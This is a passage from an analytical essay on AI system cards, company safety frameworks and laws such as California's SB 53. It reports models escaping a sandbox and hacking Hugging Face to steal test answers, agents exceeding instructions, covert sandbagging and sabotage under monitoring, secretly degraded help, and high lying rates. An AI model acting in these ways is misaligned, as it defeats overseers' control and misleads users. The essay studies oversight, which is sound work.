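But thorough documents can still inform people badly. Samadi, who compared eight release documents from four companies, writes that "length can create its own opacity". He thinks a card is strong when an outsider can follow the reasoning from a measured ability to a threshold, a safeguard, and the remaining risk. His best examples include the Claude 4 card, in which Anthropic explained the uncertainty that led it to turn on its ASL-3 safeguards, and Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, which separates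 the risk before safeguards from the risk after them. In chemistry and biology, Meta thought the model was probably high-risk without safeguards and acceptable with them. A reader who disagrees with that conclusion can tell which step to question.

OpenAI seems to have noticed the problem of length, and opens its GPT-5.6 card with the "six most important things to know". As cards get longer, such summaries become the only part that most readers see, so a card with accurate details can still mislead people if its summary is more favorable than the rest.

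### What the Simula centre could verify

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, looked for this kind of mismatch. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They examined how much of each card an outsider could check and whether the company's presentation matched its results, but didn't test the models.

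Outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on testing software that only Anthropic has, and others on very large amounts of computing power or on settings it doesn't offer customers. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It credited Anthropic with saying more than either company about how its model compared with competitors' and about contamination (test questions leaking into the training data). But it found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

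Simula's more serious complaint is about safety results that got worse. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic and found it about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, that is, to work against attempts to study its own behaviour. Mythos 5 also got worse at handling self-harm and, with its safeguards, at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic reported all of this in the card, but Simula thinks it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, and calls this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5.

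The card's summary partly supports this. On self-harm, Anthropic says that the new models perform similarly to earlier ones but admits, in mild terms, to "some regressions". On prompt injection, it highlights the best result yet on one outside benchmark. That can be true even if the model did worse on other tests, but a reader of the summary would come away with the better news. The sevenfold increase doesn't appear in the summary, where Anthropic describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly behind that of Mythos Preview. Leaving the increase out isn't necessarily misleading, since seven times a very small rate may still be small, but a safety researcher would want that kind of result near the front.

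Testing the models directly was also difficult. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, explains that independent testers couldn't evaluate Mythos 5 because only selected partners had access to it. Fable 5 was public, but its safeguards refused some requests and passed others to an older model. This happened on about 8% of tasks when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its set of ten benchmarks. Testers had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 itself or the product that customers would get. For a time they couldn't test Fable 5 at all, because a US government order led Anthropic to shut both models down for everyone.

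### Late cards, missing cards and addenda

Differences between cards are better evidence of whether they inform anyone than punctuality is, provided the differences follow the risk and not the company's convenience. If companies published cards only for the sake of having them, the cards would probably look much the same for every model, whereas a card meant to inform should say more about a dangerous model than about a harmless one. Punctuality is a poor guide because one would expect a ceremonial card to be on time too, and a useful warning has to arrive before people start using the product.

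Google's best-known lapse looks more like convenience. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. But members of the public were already using the model, with whatever risks it had, while Google promoted it as its most intelligent yet.

The next month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wouldn't get one because it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. This explanation at least refers to risk, although OpenAI alone judged whether it was true. A developer who wanted to build a product on GPT-4.1 would still have had practical questions that a card might have answered.

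OpenAI's practice has since varied with the release. In December 2025 it issued an *Update to GPT-5 System Card* for GPT-5.2, saying that the safeguards were largely the same as before. On 24 April 2026 it updated its GPT-5.5 card to describe the safeguards for developers who build on the model (OpenAI, 2026). It published a full card for GPT-6 Astra and an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a later model in the same family. Even the addendum has more than twenty headings, some for specific tests, such as whether the model respects warnings and whether it resists a temptation planted in a hard hacking exercise. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. A tool with one narrow job is close to what Mitchell and colleagues had in mind for model cards, and OpenAI still uses their term for this document.

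Anthropic's practice has become more regular and, judged by form alone, is now the most ceremonial of any developer's. In 2024 it thought an addendum was enough for Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the model was an evolution of an earlier family. By 2026 it was publishing a system card with each major release, including Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic said did not advance its capability frontier. It published the Fable 5 card on the day of the model's release.

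The contents do change with the risk, though, which would be unusual if developers were repeating a formula for its own sake. When a new model is weaker than one it has already assessed, Anthropic can rely on the earlier conclusion about AI research, as it did for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It couldn't do that for Mythos 5, its most capable model yet, so it made a new assessment of the threshold. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic also said it had raised its rating of misalignment risk that August because it was more uncertain after incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

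The remaining developers are harder to classify because they have shorter records. Meta moved from a model card for Llama 4, with sections on topics like its environmental footprint, to a much more detailed risk report for Muse Spark. That change is consistent with Meta's models having become more dangerous. xAI published little for years, and Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. The timing is consistent with xAI having decided either that its models needed the documentation or that a serious developer is expected to have a long card.

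### A safeguard that readers found

The clearest case of readers acting on a card began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic disclosed in the model's card that Fable 5 would do worse on some requests connected with advanced AI development without telling the user, so a researcher building a language model might get poor help and never know why. Simon Willison, a software developer, described the policy as "tucked away" in the card and wrote of a huge outcry.

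By the next day Anthropic had changed course. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to show users whenever the safeguard sent their request to an older model. It also promised to give developers who reach the model through their own software a reason for any refusal. On 11 June Anthropic revised the card and recorded the change in a log at the front.

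So people do read even a 319-page card, and quickly enough to affect the product within a day or so. They also learned about a safeguard they could hardly have discovered otherwise, since it was designed to go unnoticed. The restriction itself stayed, though both Willison and Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, objected to it as well as to the secrecy.

It probably helped that the passage affected the people who found it. Many were AI developers and paying customers who could demand a specific remedy. Someone who learns from the same card that a model is more likely to undermine safety research may be just as concerned, but has less leverage and can't easily say what the company should do by the next day.

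Most other evidence that anyone reads the cards comes from specialists who read them for everyone else. Mowshowitz reviews nearly every major card. Campsie and colleagues, who describe his reviews as often book-length, made their trading cards because they thought other readers needed something much shorter. Workroom Productions, which trains software testers, uses system cards in a twenty-minute exercise. Participants skim a card, pick out something interesting and discuss it, since there is "no realistic hope" of understanding one in a few minutes.

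Even Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says he tried to skip the large amount of material that has to be in a system card "in case something goes wrong" but looks exactly as one would expect. This is close to Meyer and Rowan's point about No Smoking signs. Routine results can also help readers of previous cards notice when a result has changed, but few people have read those cards.

US officials were evidently not content to rely on what OpenAI would publish about its own tests of GPT-5.6. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released the model only to trusted partners, to allow time for assessments of its capabilities, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*.

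There is much less evidence about ordinary buyers, the readers Mitchell and colleagues most wanted to help. The high scores of companies that sell to businesses suggest that some customers ask for this information. Liang and colleagues' download counts, which cover three weeks in 2022, can't show whether a card has ever led one of these customers to choose a different model.

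## Do safety frameworks change what companies release?

A system card describes a release decision after the company has made it. A safety framework is meant to affect the decision, and it does only if the company would have acted differently without it. This is hard to show, because companies also hold models back for other reasons, such as fear of a scandal or a request from the government. They can also publish a strict rule and then interpret it loosely when a launch is due.

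### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

A vague framework can't constrain a company much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who worked at SaferAI, compared twelve companies' frameworks with practice in older high-risk industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, each with a checklist, and gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. To do well on risk tolerance, for example, a company has to state the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Companies scored higher for writing "we will" than "we may consider".

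Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores were low in all four areas of the assessment:

| Area | Median | Highest score | Score for the best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
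| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The last column gives the score for a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion. Such a company would score 54% overall, three times the median. So although Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, most companies could score much higher just by copying their competitors.

No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of danger it hadn't already listed, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies wrote about "severe" or "acceptable" risk without saying how to measure it. They mostly addressed the danger of losing control of a model by describing research they hoped to do. Seven of the twelve companies gave internal auditors no role.

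The most important finding for release decisions is that companies kept their discretion over whether to stop. Most qualified serious steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "as appropriate", and did not make clear who could veto a launch. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't easily predict a company's decisions from its framework, or tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments. They think the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account.

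The scores cover only what companies wrote. A company could set a threshold too high to catch anything and still score well, while another could take careful precautions that it never put in its framework. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced its winning document, version 2.2 of its policy.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

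The strongest evidence that a framework changed a release comes from May 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's first policy, twenty months earlier, had described the kind of ability that would trigger these safeguards. When Anthropic could no longer rule out that ability, it still launched the model, but it added classifiers to block dangerous requests and tightened security around the weights.

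Karnofsky's testimony that Anthropic's protection against misuse would have been weaker without the policy is plausible. A company thinking only of next quarter's sales would probably have chosen something cheaper that annoyed fewer customers, but one thinking further ahead would also have feared the consequences if a terrorist used its model to make a weapon. So even without the policy, Anthropic would probably have added some protection, but perhaps later and less thoroughly.

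OpenAI did something similar at almost the same time. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how, in June 2025, the company set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing as its models approached the biology threshold in its framework. Both frameworks may have been working as intended. Or both companies may have been reacting to how much better their models had become at biology, and would have done the same without a framework. Comparing them with developers that have no framework, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, can't settle the question because those developers differ from them in too many other ways.

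### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's skill at hacking, a risk its safety framework no longer covered. It gave the model only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix security flaws. Anthropic had removed the references to cyber operations from its framework two months earlier, so the framework contained no threshold for hacking that the model could have crossed.

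Security worries explain the decision better. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, attackers could have used it to find flaws in widely used software while the makers were still repairing them. The phrase "responsible disclosure" fits this release better than it fitted GPT-2's, because this time there were software makers to tell and flaws to repair. That June, Anthropic likewise limited Mythos 5 to selected partners.

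Commercial motives may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to limit the model's release. A limited release attracts attention, and it saves computing power if a model is expensive to run, but neither is evidence that Anthropic would otherwise have sold the model widely. Government pressure can also limit a release, as it later did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Anthropic would probably have restricted Mythos Preview in much the same way without its framework. The framework may have helped indirectly, since a company that hadn't spent years testing its models for dangerous abilities might have been slower to notice this one. But the case shows that a company can make a costly safety decision that its own rules don't require, which weakens the argument that a framework must be responsible whenever a company shows restraint.

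### What OpenAI's framework required of Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks "of all severity levels" on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards and security standards adequate for that level.

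Because that sentence says "specified", a company could comply by writing down a standard it hasn't yet met. But another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while development continues. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

The first dispute about this threshold arose in July 2026, before OpenAI had announced anything about Astra. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a locked-down test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought the models had reached the Critical level. Nathan Calvin of Encode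 AI, an advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed this. OpenAI didn't answer but promised a technical report.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading. But he acknowledged that the phrase "of all severity levels" was open to argument, since the flaws the models used might not have been among the most serious. In August OpenAI confirmed that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower "High" level. At that level, the framework did not require OpenAI to halt development, even though the model had helped break into another company.

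### What OpenAI paused

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. News reports differed on what the company stopped and why. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development, as its framework required. Fortune (2026) reported a two-week pause eleven days later, linked it to the Hugging Face incident and called it the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

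OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe several overlapping pauses. Some of them affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries things and earns rewards for success.

| What OpenAI paused | Reason it gave | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident | Gradually, under new controls |
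| Astra activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements | Astra's possible Critical rating | As each met the requirements; many were still waiting on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The incident and, in the August statement, Astra's possible rating too | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The need for better security and more evidence of good behaviour | 28 August |

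The emergency measures in the first row followed the hack immediately, so the Astra rating didn't cause them. The cause of the two-week pause is less clear, because neither statement gives its date. In September OpenAI said it came after the incident. So the accident seems to have stopped at least some work that the threshold, as OpenAI applied it to Sol, had not.

The rating had some effects of its own, including the one in the second row of the table. OpenAI also writes that after 7 August it began to monitor Astra whenever the model used tools, not only during training and tests. It estimates that this monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Using that much suggests OpenAI wanted to do more than look careful, but it had also just learned what could happen without monitoring, so the rating may not have been its only reason.

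On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after its first warning. At first, OpenAI limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. In this test, a model facing a very hard task could attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the runs that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did.

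Other results were less reassuring. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI admits that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. Under the framework, OpenAI's case for its safeguards has to hold up even if a highly capable model can undermine them. OpenAI answers that Astra is less likely than Sol to break its restrictions and that monitoring is only a second line of defence. This argument is reasonable, but OpenAI itself decided whether it was good enough.

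Even without the framework, OpenAI would almost certainly have secured its research systems after such a public hack. Members of Congress were also paying attention, and in July had introduced a bill to require AI companies to be able to shut their models down. It seems less likely that, without the framework, the company would have announced before it finished testing that an unreleased product might be in the most dangerous category. A sceptic could reply that calling a product dangerously capable is also a way to advertise it. The framework probably accounts for that early warning, for the extra monitoring and for part of the delay.

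In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its safety framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework.

### Models held back for how they behaved

Later that September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests raised doubts about whether the model would stay within its authorised limits and report its actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). The decision had little to do with a capability threshold. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar".

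OpenAI faced several pressures that week. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the announcement came the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI had also just paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. Releasing a more persistent model then would have been politically awkward, whatever its test results.

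The commercial case for waiting was weaker, partly because OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day and a company would normally prefer to arrive with a new model. But another incident could have harmed OpenAI more than a missed launch, and it has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. The framework may have shaped the tests that raised concerns, but it seems a nervous company could have decided to wait without any framework.

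Anthropic also temporarily paused some of its advanced training that summer because of concerns about its own agents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2 September 2026). By then its policy no longer contained the general promise to pause. Both companies were therefore willing to pause briefly after their models had caused real trouble. A framework would add more if it made a company stop before the trouble, when managers have only a test result to act on.

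### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

The Midas Project has collected cases in which a company seems to have launched a model without following its own framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first model with High cyber abilities. OpenAI chose this rating as a precaution, writing in the system card that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. But the Midas Project argued that OpenAI hadn't put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework requires for such a model. These safeguards are supposed to catch a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or sabotages safety work.

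According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were required only for models that can also work independently for long periods. Its tests and experts had found no such ability in this model, although the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The Midas Project pointed out that one of OpenAI's earlier, less advanced models already led the rankings for completing tasks without help.

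The framework's text mostly supports the critics. The table of safeguards for High cyber abilities includes protection against misalignment and doesn't make it conditional on the model's independence. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range independence appears in the same row, but in the column that explains the risk. OpenAI can therefore argue that the safeguard is unnecessary when that risk is absent. The argument is weak if the company makes it only when it releases the model, because a rule that a company can reinterpret at launch will rarely constrain what it releases.

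The requirement also applies to large-scale use inside OpenAI, not to public release. Even if the critics interpret it correctly, OpenAI might have had to limit its own staff's use of the model but could still have sold it. Without the framework, OpenAI would probably have launched the model at about the same time, since it was trying to regain the lead in AI coding. The High rating did activate safeguards against misuse by customers, so the framework may have made the product somewhat safer without changing the release date.

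The Hugging Face incident made the dispute look more serious, because the models had acted on their own over a weekend, inside OpenAI's research systems. In August OpenAI disclosed that it hadn't been monitoring every run, in training or elsewhere, in which its models used tools. It also believes that the safeguards already in its products would have prevented the hack. Accepting the critics' reading in February might not have prevented it, since the models were different and a cybersecurity test may not count as large-scale internal use. But the hack showed that internal use was dangerous enough to need the kind of protection the critics were asking for.

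### Google's Deep Think and xAI's honesty limit

Google's safety framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had also run additional safety evaluations and that the results supported releasing the model.

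Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, so for seven days the public was using a leading model while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The timing makes this plausible, but Google gave a different account, and a model can also score higher if it has longer to think. A better score on abstract puzzles also doesn't mean a model is more dangerous. Still, the framework's condition is about performance, and a jump from 31.1% to 84.6% is hard to call immaterial.

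If Google did run additional evaluations, the framework may have been the reason. In that case the system worked, but nobody outside Google could see that it had. Google would probably have released the model on the same day without a framework. It could have ended most of the argument by publishing the evaluation results.

xAI's rule left much less room for interpretation. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI explained that the model was designed for coding and that the limit therefore didn't apply. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control may be greater with a coding model, because such models often act on their own. An exemption for coding models would also have been more convincing if xAI had written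 it into the framework a week earlier.

The limit didn't stop that release, but it might have influenced a later one. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a rate of 49%, just under the limit. Perhaps staff worked to make the model more honest because of the rule, which is how a framework should operate. They could also have trained it to do well on that particular test. A model that lies 49% of the time is not much more trustworthy than one that lies 51% of the time, so the result is better evidence of compliance than of safety.

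Stelling and colleagues report that an early draft of xAI's framework included specific thresholds for other abilities, but the final version left them out. Grok 4, which xAI released between the two versions, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. A company that removes a threshold after a product has passed it isn't using the threshold to make decisions, at least not as intended.

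All three disputed models reached the public, probably at about the time they would have without a framework. But the Midas Project looks for violations, so its list doesn't show how often companies follow their rules. The frameworks also gave the critics rules to quote. Without the 50% limit, few people would have noticed xAI's poor test result of 71.9%, and no one could have asked the company to explain a breach.

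### David Robinson's resignation

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, criticised these decisions in an essay for The Atlantic explaining his resignation. He wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he sees the problem as the company's culture, not a missing rule. He thinks OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next with too little room for care, and wants the leading developers to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

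Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", in which it releases a model, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. This practice developed from the staged release of GPT-2. He argued that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

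OpenAI replied to Robinson that it continues to improve its safety measures. That is probably true, but it doesn't answer him, because he was criticising the method of improving safeguards after each failure. A better answer is that OpenAI had paused training and given up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in the weeks before his essay appeared, which a company unable to slow down would not have done. Robinson could reply that it did both only after its models had broken into other people's systems.

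His testimony matters because few people have seen more closely how OpenAI's tests relate to its launches. He is still one former employee, and his judgement about the culture can't establish what happened at any particular launch. But it suggests that better rules could achieve only so much, because OpenAI's framework leaves the final decision to the company's leaders. If they expect to fix problems after each release, they can follow the framework fully, read a candid safety report and still launch.

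## What happens when law requires the practices

Since January 2026, California's Attorney General has been able to sue a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. Before that, a company's leaders could set the framework aside and face only criticism. New York, Illinois and the European Union have also written the developers' practices into their rules.

A legal requirement could make safety reports more useful if it lets officials punish false statements in them and demand the evidence behind them. But it also gives companies a reason to keep producing the required documents even after they have stopped being useful.

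### What each law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased model weights. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

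A company complies with SB 53 by describing its approach and then following it. The law sets no threshold of its own and requires no particular safeguard.

Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model, and a system card or model card counts if it contains the required information. Every covered developer must list basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. None of these requirements covers the separate error rates that Mitchell and colleagues wanted.

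The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same wording, though companies must describe their approach "in detail". The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The main difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies, and the department can write further rules, a broader power than California gave any agency. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows the same template but adds a yearly outside audit.

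The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models explains how companies can meet the broadly worded duties in the AI Act. A company can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, but it must still obey the Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by Laura Caroli for the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Code covers more dangers than the American laws, including large-scale manipulation. The Code also requires outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company can't find suitable experts.

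| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Overseer | Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | European Commission's AI Office |
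| Outside checks | Optional, but the company must describe them | Optional, but the company must describe them | Yearly independent audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
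| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU dates and fines come from the AI Act as adopted in 2024. In December 2026, only the Californian and European rules are in force.

### How law could make the documents more useful

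SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, and this applies to system cards as well as frameworks. The Attorney General could sue a company for writing that outside biologists had found its model safe when they had warned against releasing it, even if the model never harmed anyone.

Officials also receive evidence that the public doesn't. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A report published at release comes too late for dangers that arise inside the company, such as those behind the Hugging Face hack. Companies must also keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, so an investigator could compare them with the public versions.

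Late amendments weakened several of these provisions. According to the California Legislature's analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the internal-use assessments confidential. Gallagher reported that Anthropic was nearing revenue of $20 billion a year in the spring. A company with that revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine, 3 per cent of revenue, would be $600 million. A lawsuit by the state would probably hurt a company's reputation more than its finances.

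Another late amendment exempted statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. This exemption is easier to defend, because without it a cautious lawyer might delete the kind of admission that makes Anthropic's system cards informative. Even with the exemption, a company has some reason to be vague, since a vague statement is hard to prove false.

The larger problem is finding out whether a statement is false. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

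The tips may be scarce because SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and the late amendments removed contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that the changes weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An older California law still protects other employees who report a violation. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to CSIS.

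Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. They describe SB 53 as an experiment that trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. They think the law's main benefit is producing evidence that later policy can draw on. Governments that act early on AI may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks.

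The text of SB 53 supports ARI's view of the current state of checking. The law gives officials documents to read but requires no audits and sets up no inspections. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues partly concede this, writing that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat the level of detail in a framework as something California has yet to decide. But the final version of SB 53 removed the Attorney General's power to write rules, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) points out, so New York is better placed to require detail.

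### The hack that California's law missed

No fine or lawsuit under any of these laws seems to have become public by early December 2026. The Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI broke its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex was an obvious candidate for enforcement.

Companies may have reported incidents without the public knowing. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027.

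SB 53 didn't require a report of the Hugging Face hack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count even if it causes no harm, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

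The definition is narrow partly because one of the final amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. The earlier wording might have covered the hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that leaving out such a case was a mistake. A similar attack would probably be reportable under the EU Code, which has a separate five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

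OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Attorney General, the only official who can sue under SB 53, has also joined a state senator in introducing a bill for tighter rules and "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*). An accident seems to have changed opinions about the law more than eight months of published frameworks did.

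### When courts accepted procedures as proof

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but said little about what they had to do to comply. Employers created anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted these as protection against lawsuits, at first without much evidence that courts would agree.

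Courts increasingly agreed. Edelman argued that judges came to share employers' idea of a fair workplace, and so took the procedures as a sign of fair treatment. She called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law is supposed to govern help decide what that law means.

Edelman and four colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of more than a thousand federal court decisions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether the judge only mentioned a procedure, treated it as relevant to the case, or deferred to it. A judge who deferred took the existence of a procedure, such as one for handling grievances, as evidence that the employer had behaved properly, without examining whether it worked. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little power, and when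 the judge had to rule on something that no one could observe directly.

The study shows how judges reasoned, but not how many procedures were empty. Some employers may have had effective procedures. Most workplace disputes also never reach a written judgment, so the sample can't show what happened in those.

A court deciding whether an AI developer took reasonable care would be in a similar position to these judges. It couldn't observe the risk of a catastrophe, and a published framework would be among the easiest evidence for the company to produce. SB 53 doesn't make compliance a defence, since it leaves rights and remedies under other laws intact. But the Civil Rights Act didn't make grievance procedures a defence either, and judges gave them weight anyway.

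The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) is a bill introduced that February, separate from the law Illinois adopted in July. It would protect developers from liability for critical harms caused by their models if they hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A careless developer could therefore escape liability partly by publishing these documents, a position similar to the one that the judges Edelman studied took decades to reach.

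### Anthropic's second framework

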